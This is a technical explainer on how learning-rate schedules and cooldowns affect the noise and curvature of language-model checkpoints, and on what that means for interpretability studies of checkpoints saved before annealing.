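# Interpreting checkpoints saved before the learning rate is lowered

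## Learning-rate schedules, saved checkpoints and training noise

A checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights saved during training. The weights are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, use checkpoints to follow how those computations develop. Many language models now spend most of training in a phase where each step changes the weights a lot, and much of that change is random. A short final phase makes these changes smaller, and the loss, which measures the model's errors, drops. Most saved checkpoints come from before this drop. It is not yet known how far findings from them apply to the finished model, or whether processing the weights in some way would give a better copy to study.

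### Steps, rates and schedules

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). For language models the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The software then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets how far they move. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the new weights are the old weights minus η times the gradient. Most large language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, which also rescale the step for each weight separately.

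Each training step computes the gradient from one batch of text, so it differs from the gradient over all text by an error that changes from batch to batch. A bigger batch shrinks this error, and a higher learning rate increases its effect on the weights. A high rate therefore makes faster progress but leaves the weights noisier than a low rate does. Developers start with a high rate for speed and finish with a low one to reduce the noise. The planned change in the rate over training is called the learning-rate schedule, and lowering the rate to zero or near zero at the end is called annealing, or a cooldown.

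For years the usual plan was the cosine schedule. The rate climbs to its peak η over a short warmup of W steps and then follows half a cosine wave down to the end of the run at step S. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, write the falling part, for a peak rate η, as

rate at step s = (η/2) · (1 + cos(π(s − W)/(S − W)))

In practice many developers lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero. The formula uses S from the end of warmup onwards, so the developer has to know early on how long the run will be. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained a model of 36 million parameters for four different lengths, and each time the cosine that ended exactly when training did gave a lower loss than shorter or longer ones.

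A constant rate needs no such commitment, but it also never damps the noise. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD), the schedule that Hu and colleagues named, is a constant rate with a cooldown attached. The constant-rate phase ends at step T, and the rate at step s is:

- (s/W) · η during warmup, while s < W
- η during the constant-rate phase, while W ≤ s < T
- f(s − T) · η during the cooldown, while T ≤ s ≤ S

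Here f is any function that falls from 1 towards zero. A straight line works, but Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, got consistently lower loss with 1 − √((s − T)/(S − T)), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

The first two lines don't depend on S, so a developer can train at the constant rate for as long as the money and data last and decide later when to stop. This is the main reason for WSD's popularity. The checkpoint from just before the cooldown also remains a good place to resume training, whereas extending a finished cosine run requires raising the rate again, which makes the loss spike. One long run can supply finished models at several lengths, each from its own cooldown, so scaling studies need much less compute. The cooldown is also a natural time to introduce better data.

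WSD seems to perform almost as well as a cosine schedule. Hägele and colleagues found that a linear cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule on a 210-million-parameter model. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.26 with cosine and 46.20 with the linear cooldown. Hu and colleagues found that a cooldown of about 10% of the tokens was enough, while 2.5% was too short. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists WSD as the schedule used for MiniCPM, OpenCoder, YuLan-Mini, SmolLM2 and SmolLM3, though cosine was still the most common choice at the time.

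In a WSD run, the loss declines slowly for most of training, then drops suddenly once the cooldown starts. In a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that the weights changed a great deal from step to step before the cooldown, while the loss barely moved. During the cooldown, the weights changed less but the loss fell faster. In a smaller model, whose gradients they recorded at every step, successive gradients mostly began to point in similar directions once the cooldown started. These results suggest that much of the movement at the constant rate cancels out, and that an unannealed checkpoint, one saved while the rate was still high, captures the weights partway through that movement.

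### Why researchers study checkpoints

Researchers can study a finished model to find which mechanisms it contains, but not when or why they formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what they can learn from the model's training history. Its main example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied, induction heads formed within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' ability to use earlier context improved sharply in the same window. The overall loss curve had only a small bump. Researchers could have learned little about this change without checkpoints saved during the window.

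Researchers can also use checkpoints for experiments by starting several runs from the same one, changing a single factor in each, and comparing the resulting models. The hope for safety is that, if a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, inspecting checkpoints might reveal a hazardous capability before behavioural tests do. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers worked out the mechanism after training and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints.

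The survey also warns that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another, because features (directions in a model's internal activity that stand for something recognisable) drift during training. Training noise makes this drift harder to interpret. Two checkpoints may differ either because the model learned something in between or because the weights moved at random. A change in the learning rate adds a further difference. A cosine run mixes all three at every step, while the constant-rate phase of a WSD run at least keeps the learning rate fixed.

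### The noise in one dimension

A very small model shows how big this random movement is and where it goes. It is the noisy quadratic model, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used to predict how optimizers behave on real networks. Take a single weight w with loss hw²/2. The best value is w = 0, and h is the curvature: a large h means a steep valley, a small h a flat one. The true gradient is hw. The batch supplies hw + ε, where the error ε has mean zero and variance σ². One step of SGD gives

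w(t+1) = w(t) − η(hw(t) + ε) = (1 − ηh) · w(t) − ηε

So each step pulls the weight towards zero by a fixed proportion and then adds a random kick. The pull erases the memory of the starting point in about 1/(ηh) steps, the relaxation time. (If ηh is above 2 the weight overshoots further each time and training diverges.) The kick is independent of where the weight is, so the variances add:

V(t+1) = (1 − ηh)² · V(t) + η²σ²

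The variance stops changing when V(t+1) = V(t). Since 1 − (1 − ηh)² equals ηh(2 − ηh), it settles at

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average loss is hV/2, and all of it is excess, because the loss at the minimum is zero:

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

The curvature has almost dropped out of the excess loss, which is close to ησ²/4 whenever ηh is small. It has not dropped out of the variance, where h still sits in the denominator. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1 the numbers are:

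| | Steep direction, h = 1 | Flat direction, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weight | 0.053 | 5.0 |
| Typical distance from the best value | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Excess loss | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Relaxation time | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |

The weight in the flat direction is about ten times as far from its best value as the weight in the steep direction, yet it adds no more to the loss. Most of the displacement is therefore in flat directions, and the loss doesn't reveal it. This displacement should hardly affect an interpretability measurement that depends on the weights only through the model's predictions, but it might matter a lot for one that depends on the weights themselves, or on internal directions that can shift without changing the predictions.

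The relaxation times also affect comparisons between checkpoints. Two checkpoints saved 100 steps apart have essentially unrelated noise in the steep direction, which is why the loss midway between two constant-rate checkpoints can be lower than at either. In the flat direction they share about 90% of their displacement, so finding the same feature in the weights of neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that it isn't noise.

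Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 cuts the settled excess loss tenfold in both directions, to 0.0025, but it also makes the relaxation times ten times longer, at 100 steps in the steep direction and 10,000 in the flat one. If the cooldown lasts 1,000 steps, the steep direction has time to settle and its variance drops to 0.005, while the variance in the flat direction only falls from 5.0 to 4.2. A real cooldown lowers the rate gradually, so the exact figures would differ, but the steep noise would still shrink first, removing most of the excess loss it caused. The flat displacement would stay roughly where it was, so an annealed model still has noise.

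A cooldown branch reduces noise with a side run that starts from an unannealed checkpoint and lowers the learning rate while the main run continues unchanged. Weight averaging takes less compute. It takes the mean of the weights of several checkpoints from one run, so that their random displacements partly cancel. An exponential moving average (EMA) is a running version in which older steps count geometrically less. Zhang and colleagues worked out what an EMA does in the noisy quadratic. By their formula, an EMA that gives each new step a weight of 1%, and so averages over about 100 steps, removes 91% of the excess loss in the steep direction above and 9% in the flat one. To do as well in the flat direction, it would have to average over about 10,000 steps, which would mix in weights from a noticeably less trained model.

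### How far to trust the model

The table assumes that the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues instead assumed, for theoretical reasons, that its variance is proportional to the curvature. When they checked, this relationship held tightly for a convolutional network (an image model) and moderately well for a transformer (the kind of network behind language models). If σ² = h, the weights vary equally in both directions, with a variance of about 0.05, but the steep direction accounts for nearly all the excess loss (0.026, against 0.00025 in the flat one).

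Even so, most of the displacement probably lies in flat directions, because there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a spectrum close to what they estimated for a real network. Under their assumption about the noise, the 9,900 flattest directions would end up with about 99% of the total squared displacement, while the 100 steepest would account for a little over half of the excess loss. At a learning rate of 0.1, displacement in the flattest directions would take around 100,000 steps to level off, so many runs end before it does.

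In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted an extended noisy quadratic model to small language-model runs, estimating from the data how the noise varies across directions. It predicted the test loss of runs with up to about 1,000 times more compute, with less than a third of the error of a standard formula based on model size and token count. But they also found that changing the learning rate moved the fitted model's predictions more than it moved the losses of real language models. The noisy quadratic therefore looks reliable for predicting the direction of learning-rate effects, but not their size.

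The noisy quadratic also differs from real training in its optimizer, because language models rarely train with plain SGD. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) extends the noisy quadratic to optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient component, and describes the model as "deliberately minimal". Zhang and colleagues treated Adam-like methods as a rescaling that takes relatively larger steps in flat directions, which speeds up progress there and raises the settled excess loss. Somewhat reassuringly, Belloni and colleagues found that AdamW's updates in a 160-million-parameter language model consistently had a positive cosine with the direction plain SGD would have taken. Unlike the quadratic's fixed bowl, a real loss surface changes in curvature during training, and the model keeps learning while the noise moves it around.

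### What a snapshot is supposed to represent

Suppose a researcher examines the checkpoint from step t, finds that some neuron detects Python code, and a colleague objects that the checkpoint is noisy and the result misleading. Whether the colleague has a point depends on what the checkpoint was meant to stand for. There are at least these candidates:

- the run as it is at step t, noise included
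- the model one would get by stopping at step t and annealing
- the final model that the developer releases

The raw checkpoint represents the run itself exactly, so any attempt to remove the noise makes it less accurate for studying why training became unstable or what curvature the optimizer was encountering. Most questions about what a model had learned by step t are better answered by the model annealed at t, because annealing reduces the noise from the current learning rate that obscures what the model had learned from the training data. As an estimate of that annealed model, the raw checkpoint has too high a loss and an unknown error in everything else.

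The released model differs even more from the checkpoint saved before the cooldown, because it has trained on more text, and often on different text. MiniCPM's constant-rate phase used about a trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, and its cooldown used 20 billion tokens that also included high-quality and instruction-style material. If a neuron behaves differently before and after such a cooldown, either the lower learning rate or the new data may be responsible. The earlier checkpoint can be called "misleading" only with respect to a specific target, such as the released model.

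In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, objected that Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model. Losses from the middle of such a run are accurate for that run, but they are higher than the losses of models whose schedules end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of training and found that model size and token count should grow in equal proportion. They said that the use of mid-run losses had contributed to the disagreement.

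Hoffmann's group was right that losses measured before annealing are too high, but mostly wrong that this explains why its scaling exponent differs from that of Kaplan's group. The exponent is a in the rule that the best model size grows as compute to the power a, and Kaplan's group put it at 0.88 and Hoffmann's at 0.5. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 900 runs to explain the difference in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. After they corrected the compute count and the warmup, their estimate on one dataset was 0.60. Giving every run a cosine schedule matched to its length lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and another optimizer setting for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with the learning rate held constant during training. Annealing lowered the loss substantially but hardly changed which model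 size was best.

Unannealed checkpoints can therefore give clearly wrong absolute values but nearly correct comparisons. Only measurement can show whether the lack of annealing affects neurons, features and geometry as little as it affects scaling exponents.

If the target is the model annealed at t, a cooldown branch comes closest because it carries out the annealing. If each branch adds a tenth of the tokens seen so far, branches from twenty evenly spaced checkpoints take slightly more compute than a second full run. The developer also has to choose between the main run's data and the release mixture for the branch, which again raises the question of which model is the target. Averaging weights takes almost no compute, but Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the weights of a constant-rate run achieved only part of the loss reduction that a cooldown does.

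## GPT-2 and small networks: the loss between two constant-rate checkpoints

The usual explanation of why the loss drops so fast in a cooldown comes from an experiment on GPT-2. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, trained a 124-million-parameter version on web text at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. They also trained a branch from the first checkpoint, lowering the rate over the next 5 billion tokens. This gave them two checkpoints at 25 billion tokens with the same starting point, one unannealed and one annealed.

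They measured the loss along the straight line from the starting point to each endpoint. If A and B are the weights at the two ends of a line, the points on it are

(1 − α)A + αB, with α between 0 and 1

Each point on these lines is a complete network with its own loss, although training never produced the networks between the endpoints. The loss fell and then rose again along the line to the unannealed endpoint, but fell smoothly along the entire line to the annealed one.

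### A river at the bottom of a valley

Wen and colleagues compare the loss surface to a river valley, with steep walls on either side of a river that runs gently downhill. Xing and colleagues had drawn a similar picture in 2018, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the conference version of their paper. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) reduces the idea to a loss with only two weights:

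loss = c(y) + ½ · a(y) · x²

Here x is the position across the valley and y is the position along the river. The curvature of the walls, a(y), is large, and c(y) falls slowly as y increases.

Across the valley, x behaves like the weight in the noisy quadratic and keeps swinging between the walls, which adds an excess loss roughly proportional to the learning rate. Along the river, the gradient is small but always points the same way, so the steps add up to a distance equal to the learning rate times the number of steps times the slope. A high rate therefore takes the model further along the river but keeps it higher up the walls. When the rate falls, the swings shrink and the loss drops to nearly c(y).

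Suppose that the walls have curvature 1, the river has a slope of 0.01, and the gradient noise has variance 1 across the valley and none along it. After 1,200 steps, the average loss compared with the starting point on the river is:

| Learning rate | Progress along the river | Excess from swinging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | −0.0120 | +0.0263 | +0.0143 |
| 0.01 throughout | −0.0012 | +0.0025 | +0.0013 |
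| 0.1 for 1,000 steps, then 0.01 | −0.0102 | +0.0029 | −0.0073 |

The run at 0.1 has the highest loss although it has gone furthest. In the last row, the final 200 steps lower the loss by about 0.024, of which only 0.0002 is new progress.

The same arithmetic gives the shapes of both lines. GPT-2's two constant-rate checkpoints were about 10,000 steps apart, so their displacements in the steep directions should be unrelated. A point a fraction α of the way between them has, on average, (1 − α)² + α² times the excess loss of the ends, which is half at the midpoint. The annealed endpoint has little displacement left, so on the way to it the excess shrinks as (1 − α)² and doesn't rise again. This also gives an easy way to estimate the noise, because twice the depth of the valley is roughly the excess loss from directions steep enough for the two checkpoints' displacements to be unrelated.

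Neither calculation involves y, though, so a noisy bowl with no river would produce the same two curves. The interpolation is therefore good evidence for swinging across steep directions but almost no evidence for progress along flat ones. Experiments that restrict the updates provide better evidence for the river. *AMUSE* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, cites work in which updates confined to the steepest directions failed to reduce the training loss, while updates confined to the flatter ones still reduced it.

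### What the theorem assumes

Wen and colleagues also prove that SGD behaves this way on a surface of the right shape. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient always points in the direction of least curvature. Every other direction must be clearly steeper, and the river may bend only slowly. To handle noise they assume a good deal more:

- The river is a straight line, and training starts on it.
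- The noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all the steep directions and absent along the river.
- The learning rate is small enough, and the curvature near the river changes little.

Under these assumptions, the expected loss after t steps at rate η is the loss at the point of the river reached after a "time" of about ηt, plus an excess of (d − 1)ησ²/2, where d is the number of weights and σ² is the noise variance. (The noisy quadratic gives half this excess because the proof leaves out the ½ in the quadratic loss, but both are proportional to η.) For a cooldown in which the rate falls roughly as one over the number of steps, they show that the excess shrinks along with the rate, while progress along the river continues more and more slowly.

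The most worrying assumption is that there is a clear gap in curvature. The curvatures that Zhang and colleagues used to imitate a real network shrink gradually, with no obvious place to divide walls from river. In directions of intermediate curvature, noise and progress mix. Wen and colleagues suggest extending the theory to a river with many dimensions, but leave the proof to future work. The theorem also covers only plain SGD. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. On a very flat, nearly straight river, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

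### Going on from the annealed checkpoint

If a cooldown also moves the model downstream, resuming training from the earlier checkpoint loses some progress. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed WSD-S, for "simplified", which raises the learning rate again and continues from the annealed weights. They tried it on models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, with cooldowns ending at about 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The loss at these points was at most 0.006 higher than that of a separate cosine run tuned for each length. With the same total compute, WSD-S also did slightly better than WSD at about 200 billion tokens for every model size.

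With WSD-S, each annealed checkpoint lies on the main run, so snapshots need no extra branch. But the cooldowns become part of the history under study, and the learning rate keeps changing between snapshots. Wen and colleagues found that varying the cooldown's length between 8% and 12% of training made little difference. However, a cooldown that began just after a loss spike ended with a loss about 0.02 higher, so a branch started at such a point would be a poor reference.

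### The same curves in an image network

Wen and colleagues attribute the valley to the fact that some tokens in language are much more predictable than others. After "The capital of France is", the next token is nearly certain, and big steps towards it do no harm. After "I am", many continuations are possible, and the model needs small steps to learn the right probabilities for all of them. In a toy language of cities and their residents' names, they prove that the curvature associated with a city, summed over directions at the best weights, equals 1 − Σp², where the p's are the probabilities of the names. This total curvature is near zero if almost all residents share a name and larger if the names vary.

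Belloni and colleagues repeated the interpolation on the 160-million-parameter language model, trained on 3 billion tokens, and on a convolutional network with 334,000 parameters, trained to classify small photographs over about 50 passes through the data. They drew one line from the checkpoint at 80% of the constant-rate phase to the one at its end, and another across the cooldown. In both networks, the loss fell and then rose along the first line but fell steadily along the second. The image network needed a cooldown of 35% of training to match a cosine schedule, while the language model needed 20%.

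So the uncertainty of the next word can't be the whole explanation, although image labels may also be uncertain. Belloni and colleagues found support for the valley geometry. Early in the cooldown, both networks moved in directions of higher curvature than they had late in the constant-rate phase, as one would expect if they were descending the valley walls. The curvature at the current weights also rose, which a valley with fixed walls doesn't explain.

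Another explanation doesn't involve a river. Schaipp and colleagues noticed that the loss curve of a WSD run closely resembles a theoretical bound for SGD on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. Real loss surfaces aren't convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that at nearly every point they sampled, the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights, so the surface looks fairly bowl-like along the optimizer's path. The two explanations are compatible, and we can't tell them apart from a loss curve.

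### Many possible annealed models

A cooldown has a shape as well as a length, and Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, tested how much the shape matters. They trained a 210-million-parameter model on 2.7 billion tokens at a constant rate, then lowered the rate to zero over another 0.7 billion. They did this nine times for each shape, always from the same checkpoint and with the same text, but in a different order. As a reference they averaged the weights of nine models with a cooldown five times as long. They then split the gap between the shorter runs and the reference in two:

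- bias = loss of the nine runs' averaged weights − loss of the reference
- variance = average loss of the nine runs − loss of their averaged weights

Cooldown shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had low bias and high variance, and the reverse was true of shapes that cut it early. The sum of bias and variance was smallest for the square-root shape that Hägele and colleagues had favoured and for a straight line that starts at 70% of the constant rate. The pattern held in a 60-million-parameter model and on a second dataset. Changing AdamW's settings during the cooldown could affect the result as much as changing the shape did.

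The second target from the previous section, the model one would get by stopping at step t and annealing, is not a single model. Nine cooldowns that differed only in the order of the text ended at different weights, and averaging those weights lowered the loss further, so some of the noise remained after the learning rate reached zero. A researcher who compares a raw checkpoint with one cooldown branch can't tell how much of the difference another branch would reproduce. Two branches with different data orders would give at least a rough idea.

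### Is it the same model plus noise?

For the loss, treating an unannealed checkpoint as the annealed model plus some noise is a decent approximation. If the same were true of its features, a researcher could average the noise away and expect to find the features of the annealed model.

The bias that Dremov and colleagues measured counts against the idea that cooldowns only remove noise. If that were all they did, the averaged weights should have had about the same loss whatever the cooldown's shape. The losses differed because the model also keeps training during a cooldown, and it makes more progress under shapes with a higher learning rate, as the river-valley theorem predicts.

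Part of the displacement, which looks like noise, comes from the text an unannealed checkpoint trained on last. When Dremov and colleagues ran their models on text from earlier in training, the unannealed checkpoint did markedly better on the most recent batches, and this advantage ended abruptly at the last batch it had trained on. The last batches left little trace in the annealed models because the learning rate was almost zero by then. In an unannealed checkpoint, a feature for tax law, for example, might get some of its strength from a few recent documents.

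The cooldown also does not improve all predictions equally. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on sentences about their invented cities, once at a constant rate and once with a cooldown. The cooldown tended to help more when a city's names were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.388). On cities with nearly certain names, the annealed model was slightly worse on average. The correlation is moderate and the task is artificial, but the result suggests that unannealed checkpoints are more likely to distort measurements of how a model spreads its probability over several plausible tokens than measurements of factual recall.

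### From the loss to the neurons

A valley in the loss on the line between two checkpoints is evidence only that the two are on opposite sides of a low-loss region and that some of the difference between them cancels out. The loss along a line is a weak guide even to ordinary performance. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, studied image networks and found that the shape of the loss between the initial and final weights didn't reliably indicate test accuracy. When they moved one block of layers at a time, different blocks gave different curves, and the curve for the whole network didn't show these differences.

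Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) argued in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that two models must use different mechanisms if the loss rises to a barrier between them, even after reordering the neurons to match. The loss dipped between GPT-2's checkpoints instead, so this test gives no evidence that their mechanisms differed. But the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms were the same. Lubana and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean which aspects of the input a model relies on, such as an object's shape or its background. Two models could rely on the same aspects and still process them with different neurons.

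Suppose two neurons both respond to Python code, later layers use only the sum of their output weights, and the best sum is 1. The output weights are 1.1 and 0 at the first checkpoint, and 0 and 0.9 at the second. Halfway along the line between the checkpoints they are 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, so the loss forms a valley with its lowest point there. Yet deleting the first neuron would wreck Python detection at the first checkpoint and have no effect at the second. The loss is steep when the sum changes, which keeps the sum close to 1, but flat when weight shifts from one neuron to the other, so the split between them can drift freely. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that in a real model the behaviour settled while the neurons carrying it kept changing.

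Every 1,000 steps of the cooldown, Dremov and colleagues trained a linear readout on each layer to predict the next token. The readouts improved throughout, most in the last layers, but the group said it had reached no useful conclusions about what had changed in the model's mechanisms. A readout measures how well the next token can be predicted from a layer's activity, which could improve whether or not the model was still using the same neurons.

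## SmolLM3 and Apertus: curvature rises when the learning rate falls

Belloni and colleagues trained two small networks, and in both the curvature around the weights rose during the cooldown. A valley with fixed walls can't explain that rise. If large language models behave the same way, annealed and unannealed models differ in more than noise.

### The edge of stability

Even without noise, the noisy quadratic gives a reason to expect curvature to rise when the learning rate falls. Training on it diverges when the curvature h exceeds 2/η, so at a learning rate η of 0.01 it is stable only when h is below 200.

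Unlike a quadratic, a neural network's loss has curvature that changes as the weights change. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with plain gradient descent, computing each gradient from all the training data to eliminate batch noise. They tracked the sharpness, which they define as the curvature in the most sharply curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). The sharpness kept rising until it reached about 2/η. Training should then have diverged, but the sharpness hovered at or just above that limit, and the loss jumped around from step to step while still falling in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

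In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit. The limit is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold lower rate permits tenfold sharper weights. But a higher limit only allows sharpening, and they didn't know what causes it. A cooldown to zero eventually removes the limit, but by then the steps are too small to make the weights much sharper.

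### Why Adam is different

The rule holds less well for language models, because developers train them on batches and with Adam. With batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value, although high learning rates and small batches keep it lower. Adam divides each weight's step by p, the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so stability depends on h/p instead of h. With many weights, the corresponding quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after this rescaling.

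Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that with Adam's usual momentum setting, the preconditioned sharpness levelled off at about 38/η. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because the preconditioner p can grow along with the curvature h. If both double, h/p stays the same, so Adam can move into regions where plain gradient descent could not stay.

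The Adam version of the rule seems to hold in a small language model. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 100 million parameters with AdamW and a WSD schedule. Its preconditioned sharpness stayed at the limit during the constant-rate phase and rose in the cooldown. But the damage from a random change to the weights depends on the ordinary curvature, which Adam doesn't limit in this way. Whether the ordinary curvature also rises in a cooldown has to be measured.

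### Five series of checkpoints

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, took such measurements on five language models with public checkpoints. Computing Hessian eigenvalues for billions of weights is too expensive, so they used a proxy:

estimated sharpness = average of KL(predictions with weights w + ε, predictions with weights w)

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, added to every weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence is averaged over the next-token predictions on 4,000 texts, with ten draws of noise for each batch.

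For noise this small, the divergence grows with the square of the noise, so the average reflects curvature summed over all directions, while the edge of stability concerns only the direction with the highest curvature. These two quantities can differ, but in a 14-million-parameter model, small enough to compute the largest eigenvalue, the proxy followed that eigenvalue closely throughout training.

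The estimated sharpness tended to grow during training as the learning rate fell. In two models with WSD schedules, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and the Swiss project Apertus 8B, the estimated sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply in the cooldown.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from each series in the same way, for 500 steps on conversations with an assistant. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. When the fine-tuning learning rate was high, forgetting was greater in later checkpoints, and in SmolLM3 it jumped just as the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

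They also measured how far fine-tuning rotated the model's internal representations. For each layer measured, they found the main directions in which activity varied before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the angles between the two sets. In SmolLM3, the average angle at each of four layers stayed constant while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply during the cooldown. Each angle compares a checkpoint with its own fine-tuned version, so the rise means that the same fine-tuning rotates an annealed model's representations more. The angles don't measure how much the cooldown itself changed the representations.

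These results bear on the cause of catastrophic overtraining, a term Springer and colleagues introduced in 2025 for their finding that longer pretraining can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. The SmolLM3 results support this explanation, because the angles stayed the same over roughly ten trillion tokens of training at a constant rate.

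According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the learning rate fell linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps, but the proportions of web, code and mathematical text also changed over three stages of training. The change in data could therefore account for some of the rise in curvature.

### A cooldown that made no difference

To separate the effects of the learning rate and the data, Rofin and colleagues ran a small experiment, reported in an appendix. They trained a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-rate phase, saved after 3.8 million steps, for 2,000 more steps on a different web dataset. One run kept the learning rate constant throughout, while the other lowered it linearly to zero after the first 1,000 steps. The estimated sharpness followed similar curves in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly.

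They suggest that the new dataset disturbed the usual pattern or that 2,000 steps were too few. The first explanation is weaker because both runs used the new data, so it might explain why the sharpness drifted down, but not why lowering the learning rate made no difference.

The run's cooldown covered only about 2 billion tokens, while the real one covered about 1.1 trillion, more than 500 times as many. But Kalra and colleagues saw preconditioned sharpness rise in a training run that lasted only about 10,000 steps in total, so a cooldown doesn't always need hundreds of thousands of steps to have an effect. A large model late in training may sharpen more slowly. A short cooldown branch might therefore remove much of the noise without acquiring the curvature of a fully annealed model.

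Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they "technically cannot claim" that the falling learning rate causes the rise in sharpness. That is fair for SmolLM3 and Apertus, but smaller models provide better evidence of causation.

### Runs that differ only in the schedule

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models with different learning rate schedules. They estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature over all weights. Models whose learning rate had fallen ended with two to three times the trace of the model trained at a constant rate. With WSD, the trace rose during the cooldown. Every schedule used the same dataset, so the data can't explain this difference.

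*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) studies a practical problem, the damage that quantization does to a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. This rounds the weights and usually raises the loss. The paper measures the damage as the percentage increase in loss. In SmolLM3, the damage grew early in training, stayed nearly flat for the rest of the constant-rate phase and then rose sharply in the cooldown.

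The noise proxy could rise just because the weights had shrunk, since a fixed amount of noise disturbs small weights more than large ones. Quantization also provides a check on this, because its rounding errors scale with the weights, and the damage from them rose too.

They then trained a model of 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant rate, and branched cooldowns from it at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. Each time the rate fell, the quantization damage, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace all rose sharply. All 25 of the eigenvalues they tracked rose in the cooldowns, whereas at the constant rate the largest had risen for a while but the other 24 had stayed low.

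So lowering the learning rate does seem to raise curvature, at least in models of up to a billion parameters, but the final rate alone doesn't determine how sharp a model is. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a higher peak rate ended with less quantization damage than a WSD schedule, even though the cosine rate was lower for most of the WSD cooldown.

### Higher rates and shorter cooldowns

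If sharpness makes models fragile, developers should be able to reduce forgetting by keeping the learning rate high. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with a simple approximation in mind. Near the end of pretraining the gradient is small, so moving the weights a distance d raises the pretraining loss by about

½ · d² · (curvature in the direction of the move)

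For the same move, a model with three times the curvature loses three times as much.

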